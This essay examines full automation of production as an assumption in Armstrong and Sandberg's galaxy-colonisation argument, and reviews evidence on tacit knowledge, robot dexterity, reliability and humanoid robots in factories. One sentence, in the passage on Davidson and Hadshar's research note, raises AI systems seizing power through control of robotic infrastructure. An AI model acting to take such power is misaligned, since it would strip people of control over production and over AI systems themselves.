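# Full automation of production as a working assumption

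## What does the assumption say, and where does it come from?

Full automation means that machines perform every task in a production system, including building, maintaining and repairing the machines themselves. No industry works this way today, but researchers assume it when they ask how much a technological civilisation could build, and how quickly. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) states the assumption as "any task that can be performed, can be automated". A task here is a piece of work with a definable result, such as welding a seam or ordering a spare part. A job is made up of several tasks.

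Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the mismatch between the apparent likelihood of intelligent life elsewhere and the absence of any sign of it, by showing that a civilisation could reach other galaxies about as easily as other stars. They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would launch self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach. Capturing that output would first require building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun from a planet's worth of metal, which no human workforce could do by hand.

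Armstrong and Sandberg say that the assumption of full automation covers the construction of new machinery and factories, and they conclude that scale alone is then not an insurmountable obstacle. Given time, energy, and equipment that can build more equipment, even taking the planet Mercury apart becomes possible. The paper's abstract lists only "improved automation" among the technologies they take for granted, but their calculation assumes full automation.

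### Exploratory engineering

Most of the technology in the paper does not exist, so the two needed a disciplined way to reason about it. They took one from Eric Drexler, an American engineer who coined the term exploratory engineering and described the method in an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), his book on machines that build with atomic precision. Exploratory engineering means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build, without claiming that anyone can build it now. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, an entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, explains that an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as a standard design does.

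Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's example of the rocket. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking or the engineering experience to build a large space vehicle. But the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure with reasonable accuracy. Those who did the calculations were confident that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit, decades before one did.

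The method has rules for rejecting ideas. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes two of them from Drexler's appendix. They rule out any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics and any device that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. A design that passes sets a lower bound. It shows that a class of devices can perform at least this well, without showing that this design is the best one or the one people will build. Exploratory engineers choose conservative figures because the lower bound is more secure if the result holds even with pessimistic numbers.

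The definition contains two tests. Calculation can show whether a design is consistent with known physics. It is much harder to judge whether anyone could ever get from present techniques to the finished machine, as Armstrong and Sandberg admit. They give the example of nanotechnology, where published designs could in theory do many kinds of work, but "when, how and if" anyone could build them remains a far subtler matter. Drexler's rocket example makes the method look a little better than it is, because he could choose it after rockets had flown. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore say that they need some assumptions "to separate the plausible from the merely possible". Full automation is one of the two they chose, and it stands in for a development history that nobody can write in advance.

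### The companion assumption

The other assumption is that, over the long term, people can bring about, under their own control, anything that occurs in the natural world. Armstrong and Sandberg base this on people's generally good record of copying natural processes or putting them to use. They infer that self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence are plausibly within human reach "over the next few millennia, one way or another", because living things already copy themselves and brains already think.

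"Automated" in the paper means that the work proceeds without human labour, whatever does the work. Besides conventional robots, the paper mentions other routes, such as cells programmed through synthetic biology or modified animal brains.

Armstrong and Sandberg need the assumption about nature to justify a small payload for each probe. They describe an acorn as in essence a solar-powered machine of about a gram that constructs a giant factory for producing more acorns, and they use examples like this to defend a payload of one 30-gram replicator. (They keep a 500-ton design from 1980 as an upper bound.) They need the assumption about automation for the mines, refineries and factories that turn a planet into solar collectors, without which they would have no way to power the launch.

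They give less support for automation than for copying nature. They note that people have been good at automating processes and expect advances in AI to make them better at it. They also cite NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory, which they expect future generations to surpass. This argument extrapolates from a good record and one paper design, which is a different sort of evidence from a calculation of how much load an aluminium tank will bear. Drexler's rules for rejection apply to devices, so they can't be used to check a claim about "any task".

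The assumption that machines can do "any task" is broader than the argument needs. To fill space with collectors and probes, machines must do all the work of mining, refining, manufacturing, transport and repair, but they don't need to teach children or run a court. If machines could never do some task outside the production system, the assumption would be false as worded, but the calculation would still hold.

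### From automated tasks to unlimited scale

Armstrong and Sandberg pass from tasks to planets in three sentences. Spelled out, the inference has five steps:

1. Machines can perform any task that someone can perform.
2. Building a machine or a factory is a task, or a long list of tasks.
3. So machines can build machines and factories, and productive capacity can produce more capacity without people.
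4. The new capacity joins in the building, so the stock multiplies where it would otherwise grow by a fixed amount each year.
5. So a very large project differs from a small one only in the time, equipment and energy that it takes.

The step from 2 to 3 holds only if machines can do every task on the list. If machines do ninety-nine of a factory's hundred tasks, the factory still needs a person for the last one, and its growth depends on how many such people there are and how fast they work.

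Step 4 requires each machine to contribute more than its own replacement over its working life, which automation alone does not guarantee. A plant that wears out before it has made the parts for its successor will shrink, however few people it employs.

Step 5 leaves out raw material, which is not among Armstrong and Sandberg's three conditions. In their scenario, it comes from Mercury. Step 5 also doesn't cover work that nobody can do at any size. The inference applies only to scaling up tasks that are already feasible, and Armstrong and Sandberg use it this way. They find it plausible that a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, with a factory in orbit to make the collectors, and they base their calculations on a fully automated version of that operation.

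Replication does not require automation. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a spaceship carrying human couples, life support, large databases and an onboard factory would count as a self-copying probe and could certainly exist, though it would weigh thousands of tons and bring many social problems. Industry on the ground also replicates without full automation, since people and factories together already produce more of both. But a worker takes some twenty years to raise and train. Full automation removes that limit on the pace of replication, leaving only the time machines need to make more machines.

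### The arithmetic of doubling

How much a large project costs in time follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a stock of machines can build an equal stock in a time *T*, its doubling time, and that everything it builds goes into further building. After one doubling there are 2 units, after two there are 4, and after *n* there are 2ⁿ. Ten doublings give 1,024, or roughly a thousand. Twenty give 1,048,576, or roughly a million. To grow by a factor *N*, the stock needs log₂ *N* doublings, so the time is

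*t* = *T* × log₂ *N*.

| Growth in size | Doublings needed (approx.) | Time if *T* is 1 year | Time if *T* is 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10 | 10 years | 50 years |
| A millionfold | 20 | 20 years | 100 years |
| A billionfold | 30 | 30 years | 150 years |
| A trillionfold | 40 | 40 years | 200 years |

If one factory built one new factory a year, and the new factories built nothing, reaching the second row would take about a million years. With growth by doubling, each further factor of a thousand adds only about ten doublings, because the time rises with the logarithm of the size. Economists more often quote a growth rate than a doubling time. At a continuous growth rate *g*, the doubling time is 0.693/*g*, so growth of 7% a year doubles a stock in about ten years.

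An error about the size of a project does little harm, but an error about the doubling time changes the estimated time in proportion. If the job turns out to be a thousand times larger than planned, it takes ten more doublings. If each doubling takes ten years instead of the expected one, a millionfold expansion takes two centuries instead of twenty years. Armstrong and Sandberg remark that the details of their scenario are not all that important so long as the feedback loop works, which is fair for their purpose. The 500-ton probe design by Robert Freitas that they keep in reserve would need 500 years to copy itself, so twenty doublings would take 10,000 years, which is still negligible compared with the age of a galaxy. But anyone who wants to know what happens to an economy within a lifetime needs a fairly exact figure for the doubling time.

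The formula also assumes that *T* stays constant. It will not do so for ever, because each doubling adds as much as the entire existing stock and requires energy and ore to match. Growth also slows if some output goes to consumers instead of into new machines. If half does, the growth rate halves, so the doubling time doubles.

### Three readings of "can be automated"

The word "can" in the assumption has at least three meanings, and people who disagree about automation often mean different ones. One example is the task of welding a pipe in a cramped corner of a chemical plant.

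The physical reading is that no law of nature prevents a machine from making the weld. Human welders are good evidence for this, since they are physical systems that make it. The engineering reading is that people could at some point design, build and maintain such a machine. The evidence here is what engineers have achieved so far and how hard the remaining problems look. The economic reading is that somebody will find the machine worth paying for when they could hire a welder at a known wage. This depends on prices, and may be false even of a machine that already exists. Each reading is stronger than the one before it, because engineers must be able to build a machine before anyone can buy it, and they can build only what physics permits.

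Armstrong and Sandberg need the engineering reading. Physical possibility alone is too weak, because their definition of exploratory engineering requires techniques that people could plausibly reach. They don't need the economic reading. They say that the small mining operation on Mercury would be expensive and that nobody is likely to attempt it, but they don't count either fact against the scenario, because there is no fundamental technological barrier. For the calculation, they assume humanity has a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe.

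They return to motive later, when they argue that aliens would make the journey. Even that argument does not require automated industry to be profitable. It requires only that a civilisation with the energy of a whole star contain some group that wants to go and has the resources to do so, and this group can be smaller if the civilisation is richer.

### Assuming and forecasting

Assuming full automation means asking what would follow if it were achieved. The answer can be correct even if full automation never arrives, just as an engineer can correctly calculate the load on a bridge that is never built. Forecasting it would require a probability and a date. Armstrong and Sandberg give neither, and they call their result "a demonstration of possibility". Near the end of the paper, they grant that there may be some fundamental limit to what can be automated. Such a limit would help explain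 why we see no signs of alien civilizations, though it would have to apply to every species that ever developed technology.

It is easy to move from what is physically possible to how soon it will happen without noticing, and the economist Robin Hanson charged Drexler himself with doing so. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that physical law permits manufacturing far beyond today's, but objects that this tells us little about how fast anyone will get there. Drexler's engineering conclusions are as consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries before it reaches the limits as with growth falling to a tenth of that rate and continuing for millennia. Hanson guessed that advanced nanotechnology was one to three centuries away. A commenter replied that this was reasonable if human minds did all the work, but that machine intelligence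 would change the estimate.

That reply is close to the reasoning of some researchers today who start from the same premise as Armstrong and Sandberg. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought that they call rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) suppose that AI-directed robots come to do all physical work, including making more robots, and ask how fast such an industry could grow. The pace matters to them because a country that led in robotics might quickly gain a decisive military advantage, and because AI systems that meant to seize power could do so sooner if they controlled new physical infrastructure. They expect economic incentives to lead to these robots unless people choose otherwise, so they need the economic reading of "can" as well as the engineering one.

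## Can every task that people perform be automated in principle?

The usual reason for answering yes is that people are themselves physical systems, made of ordinary matter that obeys physical laws. When a person welds a pipe or traces a fault in a pump, a physical system is doing the task, so no law of nature forbids a physical system from doing it. The same is true of work that no single person could manage, such as designing an aircraft, because a team of engineers is also a physical system.

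Anyone who believes that the mind is more than physical can reject the premise. But for this belief to count against automating a task such as welding, the non-physical part of the mind would have to guide the welder's hands in a way that no machine could match. A person can believe that conscious experience is something beyond the brain without believing this.

The argument shows slightly more than bare possibility. A human body runs on roughly a hundred watts and consists of common elements, so a machine that does the same work with similar power and materials is also physically possible. But the argument doesn't show how to build one. Nobody designed human workers, who each grow from a single cell and then learn from experience, and engineers have no detailed plans for either process. Of the three readings of "can" in the previous section, the argument establishes the physical one and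 gives some support to the engineering one, but it leaves the price of the machine entirely open.

It also covers only what an existing performer does. A mechanic who repairs a pump in an hour shows that the repair can be done in an hour, but gives no evidence that anything could do it in a minute.

Because the argument is so general, a sceptic has to name a specific obstacle to building a machine that is physically possible. The obstacle economists have discussed most is that people can't explain how they perform many of their tasks.

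### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit. Driving was one of his examples, since nobody learns to drive by studying the theory of the motorcar. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, Daniel Susskind (2017) traces how economists turned Polanyi's observation into a theory of what machines cannot do.

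The theory dates from 2003, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. A worker can carry out a routine task, such as adding up a column of figures, by following explicit rules. In a non-routine task, people follow rules that they cannot state. Their examples of non-routine tasks include driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. The three economists held that computers replace workers in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine ones.

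They reasoned that a computer does only what its program specifies, and that a programmer can specify only steps that somebody understands. Since people don't understand the steps by which they recognise a face or judge a gap in traffic, they concluded that nobody can write a program for these tasks. Autor gave the strictest version in 2014, writing that the programmer must fully understand the sequence of steps and make the machine simulate precisely those steps. The 2003 paper was more careful. It limited the claim to the technology of the time and noted in a footnote that a computer need not reproduce all of a person's functions to do that person's task.

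Susskind argues that a machine need not follow the same rules as people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million moves a second, which no grandmaster does. A system for recognising skin cancer matched dermatologists by looking for patterns across 129,450 earlier cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime. The programmers didn't first have to find out how an expert thinks in either case. There are far more rules that a machine could follow than rules that people do follow, and a person's inability to explain a skill limits only machines that have to imitate that person.

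Autor later proposed that machine learning infers people's tacit rules from examples, so the tasks were more routine than they had seemed. Susskind accepts that this may be true of some tasks, but it can't explain a machine that gets the result by a different method. It is often hard to tell which explanation applies, because the newest systems are opaque. This matters little for automation, because either way a programmer can get a machine to do the task without anyone putting the skill into words.

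Susskind supports his case with tasks that Autor, alone or with co-authors, had described as hard to automate:

| Task | Year of the judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | 2003 | An early driverless car two years later |
| Reading handwriting on a cheque | 2003 | Widely available software |
| Medical diagnosis | 2003 | A system that matched dermatologists on photographs of skin |
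| Taking orders and waiting at tables | 2013 | Two US restaurant chains announced 100,000 ordering tablets that year |
| Naming a bird from a fleeting glimpse | 2015 | An app that year |

The examples on this list are limited. A tablet leaves most of the work of ordering to the customer, and it doesn't carry plates. The bird app works from a photograph, which is easier than a glimpse. Susskind notes that the 2005 car had a low level of autonomy. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson recalls that Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, was driving on public roads in 2009, but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The economists were wrong to treat driving as a model of what machines can't do, but someone who relied on their view in 2003 could have kept driving for a living for about twenty years.

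Susskind's examples are also selective, since he chose predictions that had failed, and many tasks classed as non-routine still are. He proposes replacing the old boundary with the idea of a "routinisable" task, one for which somebody can write a routine that a machine can follow, whether or not a person works that way. This is sensible, but close to true by definition. Susskind removes a reason for thinking that some tasks cannot be automated, but he does not show that every task is routinisable.

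### Control, touch and the human hand

Manual work contains more tacit knowledge than most office work. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from a company that develops AI models for robots, compares programming a robot to teaching someone the violin through verbal instructions, which leave the student with nearly everything still to learn. Nobody posts advice online about how to move your arm when you clean a greasy pan, so a model doesn't learn it from web text. The resulting mismatch, in which machines play chess well but are bad at picking up the pieces, is called Moravec's paradox. The company's explanation is that evolution made people so good at handling objects that they don't notice the difficulty.

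Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the hardware is already good enough and that the difficulty is controlling it. Industrial arms have exceeded human precision and strength for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines have done much more when people control them directly. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built structures under water and performed surgery. Binder also notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. An AI that controlled such a crude hand as well as a person does could do the same work.

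Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, believes that such control will come with AGI, an AI able to do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder reasons that to do every remote job, an AI would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require them. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an animator has to know how a glass falls, which doesn't require the real-time control needed to catch it.

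The examples of remote control are better evidence, but they also have limits. Binder says that remote control was worth the trouble only where a person could not be present, which suggests that it was a poor substitute for a worker on the spot. The wearer of a prosthetic hook also contributes more than commands, because receptors in the muscles and tendons of the remaining arm still detect stretch and force.

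In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that touch is the hard part of dexterity. Brooks has built robots for decades and founded companies that sell them. His present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investment. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, drops one, fumbles with another and finally lights it after about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has some 17,000 touch receptors of the relevant kind, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

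Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record, store and transmit them in forms that preserve what people need. Nobody has such a technology for touch, so he thinks that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoid robots on videos of people at work, were collecting the wrong data. He also says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s is still the most common robot hand.

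The match experiment also supports the other side, because the woman did light the match, though she was slow and clumsy without feeling in her fingertips. A reader of the essay made a similar point by citing a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from other people's. He said that someone without touch cannot reach into a bag's inner pocket, tell the unseen objects apart and pull out the right one. His reply is fair, because her life proves only that a person can do her tasks without touch, and those tasks don't include assembly-line work.

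Factories may not need to contain tasks like the one with the pocket. Brooks is arguing against the promise by humanoid makers that their robots will take over existing jobs with no change to the workplace. He remarks that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the work. Binder expects a lot of restructuring. Production demands dexterity because people designed it for human hands. An engineer can bolt a robot's tool straight to its arm, so the tool needs no handle or trigger. Brooks and Binder can both be right, because a factory could do without human dexterity if its designers removed the need for it. That would be much harder on a building site or in the repair of old equipment.

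Experiments since the essay have gone against Brooks on whether dexterous tasks require force sensors. Holson, who works with him, had published fifteen household challenges for humanoid robots, choosing tasks that he thought would force researchers beyond cameras and simple grippers. One was to use a dog-waste bag, and he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that he wasn't sure most robot hands could make the sliding fingertip motion needed to open it. He expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more. As he told Scientific American, Physical Intelligence completed eleven of the fifteen within about three months, including the bag and a key in a lock, using robots without force sensors. The model infers force from wrist-camera images of the rubber fingers and the object deforming.

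Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of only 52% on these tasks, after collecting under nine hours of data for most of them. A standard vision-and-language model trained by the same procedure, but without prior training on robot data, never succeeded. The robot's hardware prevented it from doing two of the hardest tasks. Its gripper was too wide to enter a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules forbid. A narrower gripper would be an ordinary improvement.

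The robots may do less well in new surroundings. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person and turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Holson says a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make such a system fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data. He has nevertheless cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least fifteen years to at least six.

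Factories can keep the table and the lighting constant. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and that the company claims 99% reliability at human speed for this one task. These cables are hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag.

Individual components of robotic touch have improved too. CACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* reports that the best camera-based fingertip sensors reconstruct a surface to within 30 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre, whereas people need two points on a fingertip to be about 3 millimetres apart to feel them as two. This comparison overstates the sensors' advantage, since one of the Johansson papers that Brooks lists found human touch receptors sensitive to detail as fine as a single fingerprint ridge. Some sensors also estimate small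 forces with errors smaller than the differences people can feel. No one has yet combined such sensors with strong, durable fingers and good control in a hand that approaches human versatility.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, still expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects many specialised robots within fifteen years. Even if he is right, he is forecasting a decade of engineering, and he gives no reason why a dexterous machine should be impossible.

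### Tasks defined by a human performer

The argument from existence does not cover some tasks, because part of the result is that a person did them. An audience that paid to hear a soprano has not received what it bought if a loudspeaker plays a flawless voice instead. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still follow tournaments between human players. Consent to surgery is a clearer case. The patient, or someone the law allows to decide for her, must give it, and a machine that printed the same words on the same form would not have given consent.

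Better engineering can't change this, because the obstacle isn't a lack of skill. But such acts matter to an automated industry only if mining, manufacturing or construction involves them.

Binder thinks that not every task can be automated, but he dismisses singing and babysitting as irrelevant to how fast physical production can expand. He is surely right about material production. A steel beam carries the same load whether a person or a machine rolled it, and a motor doesn't run better because a person wound the coils. Buyers may pay more for a hand-tailored suit, but suits are consumer goods and aren't needed to build more machines.

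The law is a more likely source of exceptions. A landowner must agree to a mine, an official may have to grant a permit, and some rules require a named engineer to certify that a structure is safe. A machine could measure the welds and check the loads to find out whether the structure is sound, but under such a rule only a person can accept responsibility for it. A legislature could change the rule, or let one engineer certify a thousand identical factories. Until it does, permits and signatures could hold up construction even if machines did all the physical work.

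### From each task to the whole system

Even if there is a machine for every task in production, a set of machines might not be able to do all the tasks together with nobody present. Each new machine creates new tasks, because something must supply it, clean it, notice when it fails and repair it. If a second machine does the repairs, it will need repairs as well. This regress can end, since two repair robots can mend each other, and the mathematician John von Neumann showed with his universal constructor that a machine can in theory even build a copy of itself. But the machines must also do all the work they create, and being able to do the original tasks doesn't prove that they can.

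No one can list in advance every task that a worker performs. An assembly-line worker does what the job description says, but also picks up a bolt that rolled under the conveyor, notices the smell of burning insulation and tells a driver that the gate is stuck. A machine could probably do any one of these tasks if engineers had anticipated it, but an unattended system also has to deal with the tasks that no one anticipated.

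Reliability is a further difficulty because small failure rates compound over many steps. If a job has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%. A modest failure rate is tolerable if a person is there to correct faults and let the job continue. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain put the reliability of the best warehouse robots above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. Even at 99.9%, a warehouse that handles 100,000 items a day would have 100 failures a day. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that stows and picks goods, calls a person when it meets an item it can't handle.

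Long jobs make this worse, because errors have more time to build up. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced that adding memory to its models let them carry out complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes, but an unattended factory would have to run for months.

Driverless taxis are in many ways the best example of machines learning a non-routine task, but they also show that a system can fail even when each of its parts works. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that their choice was safe, and Brooks recounts that these arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service in the area.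 Although the cars could do the task, Waymo had enough people on call only for faults that came one at a time, and the power cut produced thousands of uncertain cases at once.

Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could respond without human help. Engineers usually close such gaps this way, one kind of event at a time. Some mundane tasks that hardly anyone would have listed among the hard parts of driving still need a person. For example, Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to shut a car door that a passenger has left open.

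An industry that runs without people doesn't have to repair every machine. If a robot jams, the others can abandon it and build a replacement, as long as they build machines faster than they lose them. Faults that affect every machine at once, such as a bad software update or a loss of power, are more dangerous because they also stop the machines that would do the repairs. On Mercury, where Armstrong and Sandberg place their mines, there would be no technicians, so the factories would need a way to restart without the failed equipment.

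## How much of manufacturing runs without people today?

Machines do much of the heavy and repetitive work in modern factories, but people still outnumber robots by about 60 to one. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use worldwide at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. For 2023, it reported an average of 162 robots for every 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. South Korea had the highest ratio, with 1,012 robots per 10,000 employees.

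An industrial robot in these statistics is usually an arm fixed to the floor that welds, paints or moves parts along a programmed path. The count leaves out machine tools, conveyors and the pumps and valves of a chemical plant, so it misses automation in industries such as oil refining, where a few operators in a control room run equipment that works day and night. It also doesn't show how many of a factory's tasks the robots do. The evidence on that comes from individual plants.

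### Running with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory is one whose machines run unattended, so it needs no lighting for workers. The best-known example is near Mount Fuji and is run by FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls. In 2003, the magazine Business 2.0 reported that robots there were already building about 50 other robots a day and could work for up to 30 days without supervision.

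In 2012, the New York Times described a Philips plant in Drachten, the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms made electric shavers three shifts a day, every day of the year. Each shift still had several dozen workers, about a tenth as many as at a Philips plant in China that made shavers by hand.

Products like these suit unattended production because factories make them in large numbers from rigid parts that arrive in the same position each time. People do the work that varies more. When the product changes, they fit new grippers and fixtures, load new programs and run trial pieces until the results are right. They also clear jams and work out what caused them. Technicians replace worn cutting tools and leaking seals, and other workers bring in raw stock and take away scrap.

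Lights-out production reduces human work and moves the rest to more convenient hours, but it doesn't eliminate it. A machine shop can run unattended overnight if the day shift has loaded enough metal blanks, and a machine that breaks a tool at midnight stops until someone arrives. FANUC's factory could run for 30 days before people had to return. That is impressive for a plant on Earth, but far short of what the mines on Mercury would need.

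### Tesla's attempt to automate final assembly

Carmakers have long used robots to stamp, weld and paint car bodies. They leave most of final assembly to people, who fit the wiring, hoses, seats and trim. Tesla tried to automate much more of this work for its Model 3 at its factory in Fremont, California. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla completed only 2,425 in the entire fourth quarter.

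Musk told CBS News in April 2018 that Tesla had built a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" to move parts, and had removed it because it didn't work. He wrote on Twitter the same week that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". The next month he told investors that a robot meant to lay a fibreglass mat on the battery pack often failed to pick up the mat. The mat turned out to be unnecessary. The noise staff thought it was there to prevent fires, and the battery staff thought it was there to reduce noise.

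The robots of the time couldn't reliably handle soft parts, which change shape when touched. Tesla had also automated its assembly process before it knew which steps it needed, and a specialised machine is much harder to reassign than a worker. The company replaced some of the machines with people, added an assembly line in a large tent outside the factory, and reached 5,000 Model 3s a week at the end of June 2018.

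Both problems have since become easier. In its later Model Y, Tesla replaced about 70 parts of the rear underbody with large castings, so those parts no longer had to be joined. Robots can also now handle some flexible parts, such as the battery cables at CATL.

Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* reports that Tesla announced it would convert the Model S and Model X lines at its Fremont factory to make a humanoid robot called Optimus. According to Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (2026), Tesla told shareholders in October 2026 that the first production-quality robots had come off those lines. It hopes to deliver Optimus to outside customers towards the end of 2027.

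### Humanoid robots in car plants

Several carmakers are trying humanoid robots in jobs that don't suit conventional ones. Conventional robots work best where engineers build the line around them. But most car plants occupy halls designed for people, and rebuilding them often costs more than the robot, as Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* explains. A humanoid could in principle take a worker's place without changes to the building.

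The best-documented trial took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, a robot made by Figure AI, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. According to the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about three for each of the 30,000 cars.

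Figure AI also describes its targets for the trial, but doesn't report whether the robot met them:

| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a whole cycle | 84 seconds | None |
| Time to load the parts | 37 seconds | None |
| Cycles with all three parts in place | Over 99% per shift | None |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | None per shift | None |

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, so 1,250 hours works out to roughly 150 seconds per cycle, against a target of 84. This doesn't prove that the robot was slow, since the hours may include time spent waiting for the line. A ten-hour shift at the target pace has about 430 cycles, so a robot with a 99% success rate would get about four wrong per shift.

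Some of Figure AI's earlier claims were exaggerated. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in February 2025 that a "fleet" of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a robot had only practised outside production hours until some time in March, and that a single robot had since begun doing the same limited task during live production.

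The forearm, which has to fit three joints and their electronics into a small space without overheating, failed more often than any other part of Figure 02. Figure AI redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03, which went to Spartanburg in 2026 for a harder job. According to TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026), the robot takes unsorted parts from containers and puts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated vehicle then takes the parts to the employees who fit them to the cars.

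Parts may be shifted, turned or partly hidden, so the robot can't repeat a fixed series of motions. It also has to step, lean and balance while grasping them with both hands. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls the work a "first demonstration" of such a job at the plant, but gives no hours, error rate or number of interventions.

Nobody has shown that humanoids can move between jobs as factory workers do. Figure 02 did one task throughout its trial. According to Centrum.cz, humanoids slow down or stop when they encounter a different part or an unexpected position, and no company has publicly documented that they pay for themselves on a factory line. Renault, which has 11,000 conventional robots, says human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable, but it plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027. Hyundai tested Boston Dynamics'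 Atlas robot in October 2025 and intends to put it into service from 2028.

### Robots that build robots

In September 2026, two Chinese companies opened production lines for humanoid robots. One of them, UBTech, started its plant in the southern city of Liuzhou on 12 September. It claims that the plant achieves "robots building robots", according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*. The planned capacity is more than 10,000 humanoids a year, and Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that one leaves the line every ten minutes.

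UBTech's own Cruzr robots work alongside human staff at the plant, unloading pallets, stacking goods and carrying materials. Driverless vehicles and forklifts connect the assembly, testing and storage areas. Software developed with Siemens schedules the work and records the parts in each robot. For final assembly, the plant has rotating worktables, collaborative robots (arms that can work safely next to people) and power-assist manipulators, which carry the weight of a part while a person guides it.

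The collaborative arms help workers tighten the more than 2,000 screws in each humanoid, according to *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, a report on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. The humanoids in Liuzhou therefore mostly fetch and carry, while people and more conventional machines assemble the new robots. Each finished robot then undergoes more than four hours of tests.

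UBTech has not disclosed how many people work at the plant, which steps they do by hand or how often they have to correct the machines. Its capacity figures suggest ordinary working hours. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 210 eight-hour shifts. A line that ran day and night at that pace would make more than 52,000 a year.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), another Epoch AI study, reports that Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its American factory, which also has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. The study puts current production at only 150 to 500 a year, at most a twentieth of the target.

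UBTech hasn't published the output of its Liuzhou plant. In a 15 September post, shown in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the company said it had gone "from 1,000 to 10,000 units" in less than nine months. This must refer to capacity, since the plant had opened only three days earlier. The company's sales are a better guide to how busy the plant might be. UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 of them were full-size. If the industrial models from Liuzhou count as full-size, full-size sales would have to grow more than fivefold to use the planned capacity.

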